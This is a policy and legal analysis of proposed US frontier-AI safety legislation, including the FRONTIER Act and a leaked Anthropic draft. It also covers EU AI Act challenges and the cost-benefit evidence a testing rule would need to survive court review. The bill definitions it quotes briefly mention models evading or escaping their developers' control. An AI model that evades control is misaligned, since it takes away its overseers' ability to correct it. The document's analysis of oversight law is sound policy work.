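The main safety bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In September, LegiScan listed it as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for developers' safety frameworks and license private evaluators. The largest developers would have to hire one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency.

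All regulations under the bill would go through notice and comment, and the bill does not exempt them from ordinary court review. The table applies to the main decisions the four classes of statute: those that forbid considering cost, permit it, imply it through a broad word or expressly require it.

| Decision | Operative words | Treatment of cost | Who has to persuade whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the rules for safety frameworks | "necessary or appropriate" | Arguably implied by a broad word | A challenger must persuade the court |
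| Raising the size thresholds for coverage | "anticipated effect of the modification on the entities" | Expressly required, but no comparison with benefits | A challenger must persuade the court |
| Licensing an evaluator | benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk" | Expressly required for the model, silent on the cost of the rules | The applicant must persuade the Under Secretary |
| Suspending a model | "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Permitted | The Secretary at a hearing, then the developer in court |

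The Under Secretary would have to issue the first framework rules within 180 days. Congress would already have decided that some rule was worth having, as it did with the SEC's rule on minerals from Congo, so a challenger could only argue about the details. Updates are more open to attack. In *Michigan*, the EPA had to find regulation "appropriate and necessary", but under this bill either word is enough. An official who wanted to avoid a dispute over cost could call an update necessary and cite the 2026 ruling on train crews, where "necessary" did not require the railway regulator to count lost savings. A careful official would estimate the cost anyway, because a challenger could still argue that cost is an important aspect of the problem under *State Farm*.

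The words about licensing come from an explicit balancing test. Evaluators would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Under the bill's definition, a very useful model could remain far more dangerous than it needs to be. A model with benefits of $100 billion a year and an expected catastrophic loss of $20 billion would pass with no further safeguards. The usual cost-benefit analysis of a rule would also consider added safeguards, such as one that costs $50 million and saves $10 billion by halving the risk.

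Courts would rarely review how this test is applied to a model, since private evaluators, not an agency, would apply it. The bill sets fines for developers that refuse an assessment or withhold a report, but not for failing the test. The test would come before a judge mainly when the Under Secretary refused or revoked an evaluator's licence. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the evaluator's plan will ensure that the models it assesses pass the test. An applicant could then challenge how the government estimated the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

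### Suspending a model in an emergency

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain harmful acts without real human oversight, or evading control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all the American bills it compared use similarly high thresholds for deaths and damage. These thresholds set a minimum severity but no minimum probability, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident is "material" and, if so, whether it can be imminent.

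The bill does not mention the cost of suspending a model. It provides that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so the Secretary could decline to suspend a model that hospitals depend on. After *Entergy*, a court would most likely read the bill's silence as allowing the Secretary to consider cost but not requiring it. A developer would cite the *Michigan* dissenters' presumption that cost matters. The Secretary would answer that Congress listed what a suspension order must contain, including the facts, the reasons and any corrective action that would remove the danger, and left out cost. A court would probably accept that answer in an emergency.

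The developer has a better argument if the order is broader than it needs to be. The Secretary may limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to the time when specified safeguards are missing. An official who shut down a model completely without discussing these options would repeat the highway safety agency's mistake over airbags. A judge could fault the order for that without an estimate of the probability of disaster.

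A suspension would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order after making a new finding on the current facts.

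Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire and issued no final one, the developer could lose 45 days of business without any judge considering whether the suspension was reasonable. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue, but must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Only the federal district court in Washington can hear the case, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The stricter Fifth Circuit therefore can't review emergency orders. The bill has no such restriction for ordinary regulations, so a developer in Texas could still challenge those there.

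The bill would also narrow the government's use of export controls. It makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. Commerce might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country, and judges would then have to decide what its real reason was.

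### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. It would have to prove a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

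The burden of proof would therefore rest on the government from the start. Under the Anthropic draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the private evaluators (quoted in Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would decide for herself whether the danger was real, rather than review an agency's reasons as in *State Farm*. Masur and Posner trust judges to check an expert's figures, but here a judge would have to choose between rival experts on whether a model could soon help to make a weapon, with little time and no presumption in favour of the government.

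The draft belongs with the statutes that expressly require attention to cost, although it places that duty on the judge. She would have to consider the harm that blocking a model "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell her to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Supporters could reply that she must already have found an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties, and that she could not sensibly consider the harm an order would cause without considering the harm it would prevent.

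That reply works for very large disasters but not for those near the threshold. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 60 deaths in the next month. The expected toll is six deaths, or $66 million at $11 million per death. If blocking the model costs its developer and users $5 million a day, the cost passes $66 million after about 13 days. A judge who made this comparison could refuse to block the model for longer, even though the government had proved everything the draft requires. If the same model might kill a million people, the cost of blocking it would hardly matter. The draft would be clearer if it specified whether proof of the risk is enough or whether the harm to the developer can outweigh it.

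According to Hashim, the department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. It could therefore never impose a costly standard on developers, and a court would have almost no regulations to review. Anthropic's own June policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a lower threshold, under which the government could block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even if the risk is not imminent.

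Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft does not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

Other proposals are harder to classify. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been preparing a bill whose text was not public when Semafor reported on it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a report that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to stop models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for the Energy Department to test powerful models before they reach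 the market. Developers could challenge the department's testing rules and decisions unless the law barred such challenges. Bernie Sanders plans a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development. If Congress imposed such a ban itself, a court could not strike it down for costing too much.

### A challenge in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing, security and reporting. LawAI notes that only the Commission enforces these rules. A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the classification as disproportionate, meaning more burdensome than its aim requires. The judges usually leave the Commission wide discretion on technical questions. But in *BASF Agro v. Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil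 because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, as its own guidance on precaution required. On the same day, in a case brought by Bayer, the court upheld restrictions on other insecticides because the Commission had considered the economic effects, though it had not measured them precisely. The EU duty is therefore closer to Sunstein's approach than to Masur and Posner's. It may not apply to the classification of a model, because the Act's criteria concern a model's capabilities and reach, and the Commission could argue that legislators had already accepted the cost of the resulting duties. A short assessment of the likely burden would reduce the Commission's risk of losing on this point.

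### The obstacles to requiring approval

None of the US measures described so far openly requires a developer to get a government licence before releasing a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether courts would accept such a requirement, which it compares to the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher think it could survive if Congress clearly authorised it. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects a clear statement from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, so an agency could not rely on an old, general statute.

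Mark and Scher also consider the free speech argument that a licence to release a model is like a licence to publish. They expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and expect courts to tolerate an approval scheme with fair procedures. They think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They see little due process risk as long as the law defines what a developer is entitled to and from when.

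The largest obstacle they identify for an approval scheme is that rulemaking may be too slow for the pace of AI. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline has to cover a proposal, public comments and a final rule, but OIRA can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule at each of two stages, which could use up all the time available. The department would then be tempted to skimp on the economic analysis, and the pipeline agency lost the valve case partly because it had done so. Emergency orders avoid the delay because they don't go through notice and comment, but they can't replace a settled standard that developers know before they build a model.

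RAND, a policy research organisation, studied political and practical obstacles by asking 24 specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They were uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most of the measures, and became more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on.

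The study collected opinions and did not analyse the law, so these answers do not show that courts would strike down mandatory measures. The answers are also old for this subject, since the experts gave them in January and February 2025. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. In March 2026 the White House still opposed any new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Four months later, members of both parties introduced a bill that provides for licensed evaluators and emergency suspensions. The bill may never pass, but the experts' prediction now looks less likely to hold.

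## What economic record a frontier AI rule would need

Suppose Congress lets an agency require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The agency issues a rule, and a developer sues. The agency can find out what the tests cost, but it can't observe how often catastrophes would happen without them or how many the tests prevent.

Masur and Posner would have the agency publish its best estimate of the yearly probability of catastrophe with and without testing, along with cost figures. Sunstein would also want cost estimates but would accept reasons in place of the probabilities, ideally with a break-even figure.

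If cost counts only where Congress says so, as some lawyers think, the record an agency needs depends on the statute. If the law required testing "to the extent feasible", the agency would have to show that developers could do the tests and stay in business. It might also have to find that the risk is significant, a finding OSHA failed to make for benzene. Under a phrase like the FRONTIER Act's "necessary or appropriate", the agency would be safer with a cost estimate.

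### What the rule would cost

Paperwork would probably be the smallest cost. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting for developers of the most advanced models and estimated that it would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought this estimate was far too low. The highest outside estimate he cites, from the head of a crypto-payments company, is $815,500 a year per company. Even at that rate, 15 companies would pay about $12 million a year in total.

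Official estimates of paperwork are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 audit of 200 of them, in which 76 gave no dollar value for the hours and one was too low by as much as $270 million. He also asked three chatbots how long the Commerce Department's reports would take in the first year, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. A judge would be unlikely to prefer a chatbot's guess to the department's, but the spread suggests that the agency should ask developers for their own records.

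Testing would cost more than reporting because it takes skilled staff and computing power. The available cost figures are mostly for other measures. *Position* (2025), for example, proposes that developers release a small copy of each frontier model for outside researchers to study. It itemises direct costs of $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the plausible but unmeasured prediction that complying with frontier regulation in general would cost a small fraction of the cost of development.

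California's cost estimates for its privacy rules run to billions of dollars, mainly because the rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses. An agency that used those estimates to predict the cost to a dozen AI developers would repeat the mistake of the pipeline regulator, which applied data on one kind of pipeline to another.

Delay could cost far more than compliance. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They calculated that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond its price. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion,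 up from $116 billion a year earlier.

Under a testing rule, people would keep this value because they could go on using the models already available. They would lose only what a new model adds, for as long as testing delays it. The surplus grew by $67 billion in a year. If new models caused all of that growth, and testing delayed every model by one month, users would lose about $5.6 billion a year ($67 billion ÷ 12). The true loss is probably much smaller, because much of the growth came from new users and the average value per user fell slightly between March and July. If developers could run the tests while they finished a model, there might be no delay.

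Each side could use the survey to support a different number. A developer would point out that 12% of users refused even $500, so the average is probably too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports a June and July 2026 survey, gives a median expert forecast of about $450 a month, using a method that allowed higher offers. The agency would reply that the median user in March wanted only about $11, and that people may overstate what they would demand when the question is hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out what businesses gain from AI and any harm it does to other people.

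The value of forgone research is harder to estimate. The Cato Institute describes the long-run cost of regulating AI as the projects, products and innovations that never appear. Forecasts give some idea of the stakes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

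These forecasts compare two very different futures, and a month of testing would not turn one into the other. But if the gap in deaths opened evenly between 2026 and 2050, and the rule delayed all of that progress by a month, about 4,000 more people would die of the three diseases each year. The assumption is extreme, and many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. The agency should still address the possibility, because a developer is likely to raise it.

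The rule could also weaken competition. A $5 million test is a trivial expense for a company spending $1 billion to train a model, but a serious one for a company spending $20 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that companies with enough computing power to be covered will usually be able to afford the scrutiny. A size threshold would therefore protect small developers, but the agency could not claim to reduce the risk from models below it. Foreign competitors are a bigger problem. Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, warns in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI development, other countries may be tempted to increase the risk for economic gain. American developers would then lose business, and the rule would prevent less harm.

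### What incidents, tests and forecasts can establish

Recorded incidents can show that a kind of failure happens and, if it is common, how often. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, gives a median expert forecast for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A rule costing $2 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing a twelfth of that $24 billion difference, even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

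Testing whether an AI model helps with biological weapons may do nothing to reduce fraud. The agency would have to show that its tests would reduce fraud losses, and a court might treat that reduction as an ancillary benefit. The agency also can't work out the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from a count of small thefts, because nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow.

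Evaluations of dangerous capabilities show what a model can do under test conditions. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That is good evidence that a model could help someone who wanted to make a virus. But the test does not measure how many people want to make one, whether they could get the materials, or whether they would succeed.

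Experts have to supply those missing steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. They underestimated the speed of AI progress, but that error doesn't show whether 1.5% is too high or too low.

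Forecasts for AI disasters in general vary with the size of the disaster and the speed of progress. In the 2026 survey on major risks, experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70% among people with strong records in forecasting tournaments and 35% among the public. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' median is equivalent to about 4% a year.

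For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median expert forecast was much lower:

| Speed of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians, and individual experts disagree far more. Chevalier notes that some of their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are as low as the risk from asteroids. That risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year for a strike causing mass casualties in one area, and 1 in 700,000 a year for one that might end civilisation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

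A forecast can help an agency in court, even though it only records what informed people believe and nobody can check a 0.08% forecast against events. The benzene decision lets an agency make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support, and a published survey shows that the agency did not invent its number. But if the agency quoted only the highest forecasts, a judge could fault it for ignoring the rest, as Judge Ginsburg faulted the SEC for relying on the two most favourable studies.

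### A rule that costs $2 billion a year

If the testing rule costs $2 billion a year, including delay, and the catastrophe it addresses would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even when it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion). If testing removes a fifth of the risk, the starting risk must be at least 1% a year for the rule to break even. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a starting risk of 0.1% a year is enough.

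The agency could also count deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values each avoided death at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1.42 trillion. The last row of the table assumes the death of 34 million people, a tenth of the American population.

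| Loss | Reduction needed each year | Starting risk needed if the rule removes a fifth of it | Starting risk needed if the rule removes 2% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points | 1% a year | 10% a year |
| 100,000 deaths ($1.42 trillion) | 0.14 | 0.7% | 7% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million deaths ($14.2 trillion) | 0.014 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 34 million deaths ($483 trillion) | 0.0004 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

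Smaller disasters do not justify this rule, even though experts think one is likely. For an event that does $100 billion of damage, the rule would have to cut the yearly risk by 2 percentage points to justify its cost, which is half of the 4% risk implied by the experts' forecast. Preventing an event that kills 50 people is worth $710 million, so the rule would have to prevent almost three such events a year.

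The epidemic forecasts are more favourable, but only if enough of the dead would be Americans. By the median specialist's estimate, AI raises the yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Removing a fifth of that increase would cut the risk by 0.24 points, more than the 0.14 needed if 100,000 Americans would die. But the question did not specify where the deaths would occur, and the reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on people in the United States, about 4% of humanity. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, about 4,100 of the 100,000 dead would be American. The loss would be about $59 billion, and the rule would have to cut the risk by 3.4 points, more than twice the entire risk. If the epidemic killed as many Americans as Covid-19, about 1.3 million, a cut of 0.011 points would be enough.

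If the agency also counted deaths abroad, it would have to include them in its estimate of the cost of slower research, since nearly all deaths from malaria and tuberculosis happen abroad. Otherwise it would be as inconsistent as the SEC was in *Business Roundtable*.

The case for the rule is strongest for the largest catastrophe. If AI progress is slow, the median expert forecast of 0.08% by 2030 is about 0.018% a year, nine times the starting risk needed in the last row of the table. If progress is rapid, the risk is about 0.22% a year, more than a hundred times that threshold. Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per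 person in a year. In his baseline, the country should spend 15.8% of its output on reducing the risk. A rule costing $2 billion would use less than 0.01% of output.

Jones finds that such spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and the available methods don't work well. He had to assume how well they work, and the agency would have to do the same.

### The assumption a challenger would attack

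The weakest assumption in the example is that testing removes a fifth of the risk. The agency could defend it by breaking it into parts. Suppose tests detect a dangerous ability 70% of the time, developers hold back or fix the model in 60% of those cases, and the rule covers models that account for half the risk. Testing would then remove 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about a fifth, of the risk.

A challenger could then dispute each number separately. If most of the risk came from foreign models and only a tenth from covered models, testing would remove about 4% of the total. With a $1 trillion loss, the starting risk would then have to be nearly 5% a year instead of 1%. The agency can get evidence for some of these numbers, for example by giving testers models with known dangerous abilities and counting how many they detect. But it has no comparable way to measure the share of the risk that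 comes from foreign models.

The biosecurity survey offers some support for a large effect. The specialists also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year, falling by about two-thirds, to 0.4%, with safeguards against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. But those measures block an attacker directly, while a test only produces information that somebody has to act on. The agency could not credit its testing rule with the effect of screening DNA orders.

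A challenger might also dispute the dollar value placed on each life. Chevalier questions whether people value avoiding extinction as much as the combined value of all the individual lives. She estimates that American spending on defence against asteroids implies a value of about $0.75 million a life. At that value, the starting risk in the last row of the table would have to be 0.04% a year for the rule to pass. It would fail under the slow-progress forecast and pass under the rapid one.

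That is a weak reason to lower the official figure, because a government can spend too little. Chevalier herself suggests that voters may struggle to judge small probabilities. The agency would be safest using the standard value, because departures in either direction attract criticism. In a Federal Register (2026) notice, the Consumer Product Safety Commission cited experts who objected to its plan to double the value for children.

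In court, a developer might do better to challenge the agency's $2 billion cost estimate than its risk estimate. Judges have tolerated guesses about rare harm while checking costs line by line. If the agency had left out a month's delay worth $5.6 billion, the true cost would be $7.6 billion. For the rule to break even, the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss before the rule would then have to be 3.8% rather than 1%. A developer could show the omission from the agency's own documents, without having to persuade the judge of anything about the probability of catastrophe.

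### How likely such a rule is to fail

People disagree about whether a frontier AI rule would survive court review. A 2024 study, based on legal scholarship and conversations with a few lawyers, concluded that it probably would, though the study was written just before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. About 30% of the rules challenged in court fail, but few of those cases are decided on a close reading of the economic analysis. The study argued that when judges do read the analysis closely, they want a reason for each choice and rarely ask whether the choice was right. Its main example was the CFTC's registration rule, which survived without a figure for its benefits. For a $600 million rule against financial crises, the study tentatively estimated that four paragraphs on the benefits would be too few and several pages would be enough.

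By the study's own account, most of its judgements rested on two to four sources or conversations, and some on only one. It could not predict the effects of the end of *Chevron*, and it suggested that some recently appointed judges might ignore precedent. It also left open how a new administration would use White House review.

The 2026 train-crew ruling supports the study's view that courts accept unquantified benefits when the agency gives reasons. An agency would have a good chance of similar treatment if it explained why nobody can measure the risk from frontier AI and set out the tests and forecasts it relied on. The comparison has limits, because the railway regulator expected its rule to cost very little, while the AI rule would cost $2 billion a year.

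The study now looks too optimistic about costs. The D.C. Circuit vacated the four pipeline repair standards in August 2024, and the SEC lost in the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits in 2025 even though it had given a reason for its choice each time. A long explanation doesn't guarantee success either, since FSOC gave one and still lost to MetLife.

The 30% failure rate is also a poor guide to a rule like this one because it averages over rules of every kind, while a $2 billion rule would face well-funded opponents who could hire economists to look for mistakes. Cecot and Viscusi found that judges criticised the analysis in 40% of cases. That figure is closer to the agency's risk, though such criticism did not always defeat the rule.

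The end of *Chevron* matters more for the statutory question than for the economic analysis, because the agency could no longer safely prepare its record around its own reading of the law. The Fifth Circuit would also be more likely than the D.C. Circuit to reject the same economic analysis.

The study set aside the possibility that the agency would abandon the rule before a court reviewed it, which has become more likely since 2024. Under the January 2025 order on deregulation, agencies must identify ten rules for repeal for each new one and offset the new rule's cost. The order exempts rules that concern national security, so a testing rule could be exempt if the White House agreed that it fit that description. Otherwise, the agency would have to find $2 billion a year in savings from other rules before issuing it.
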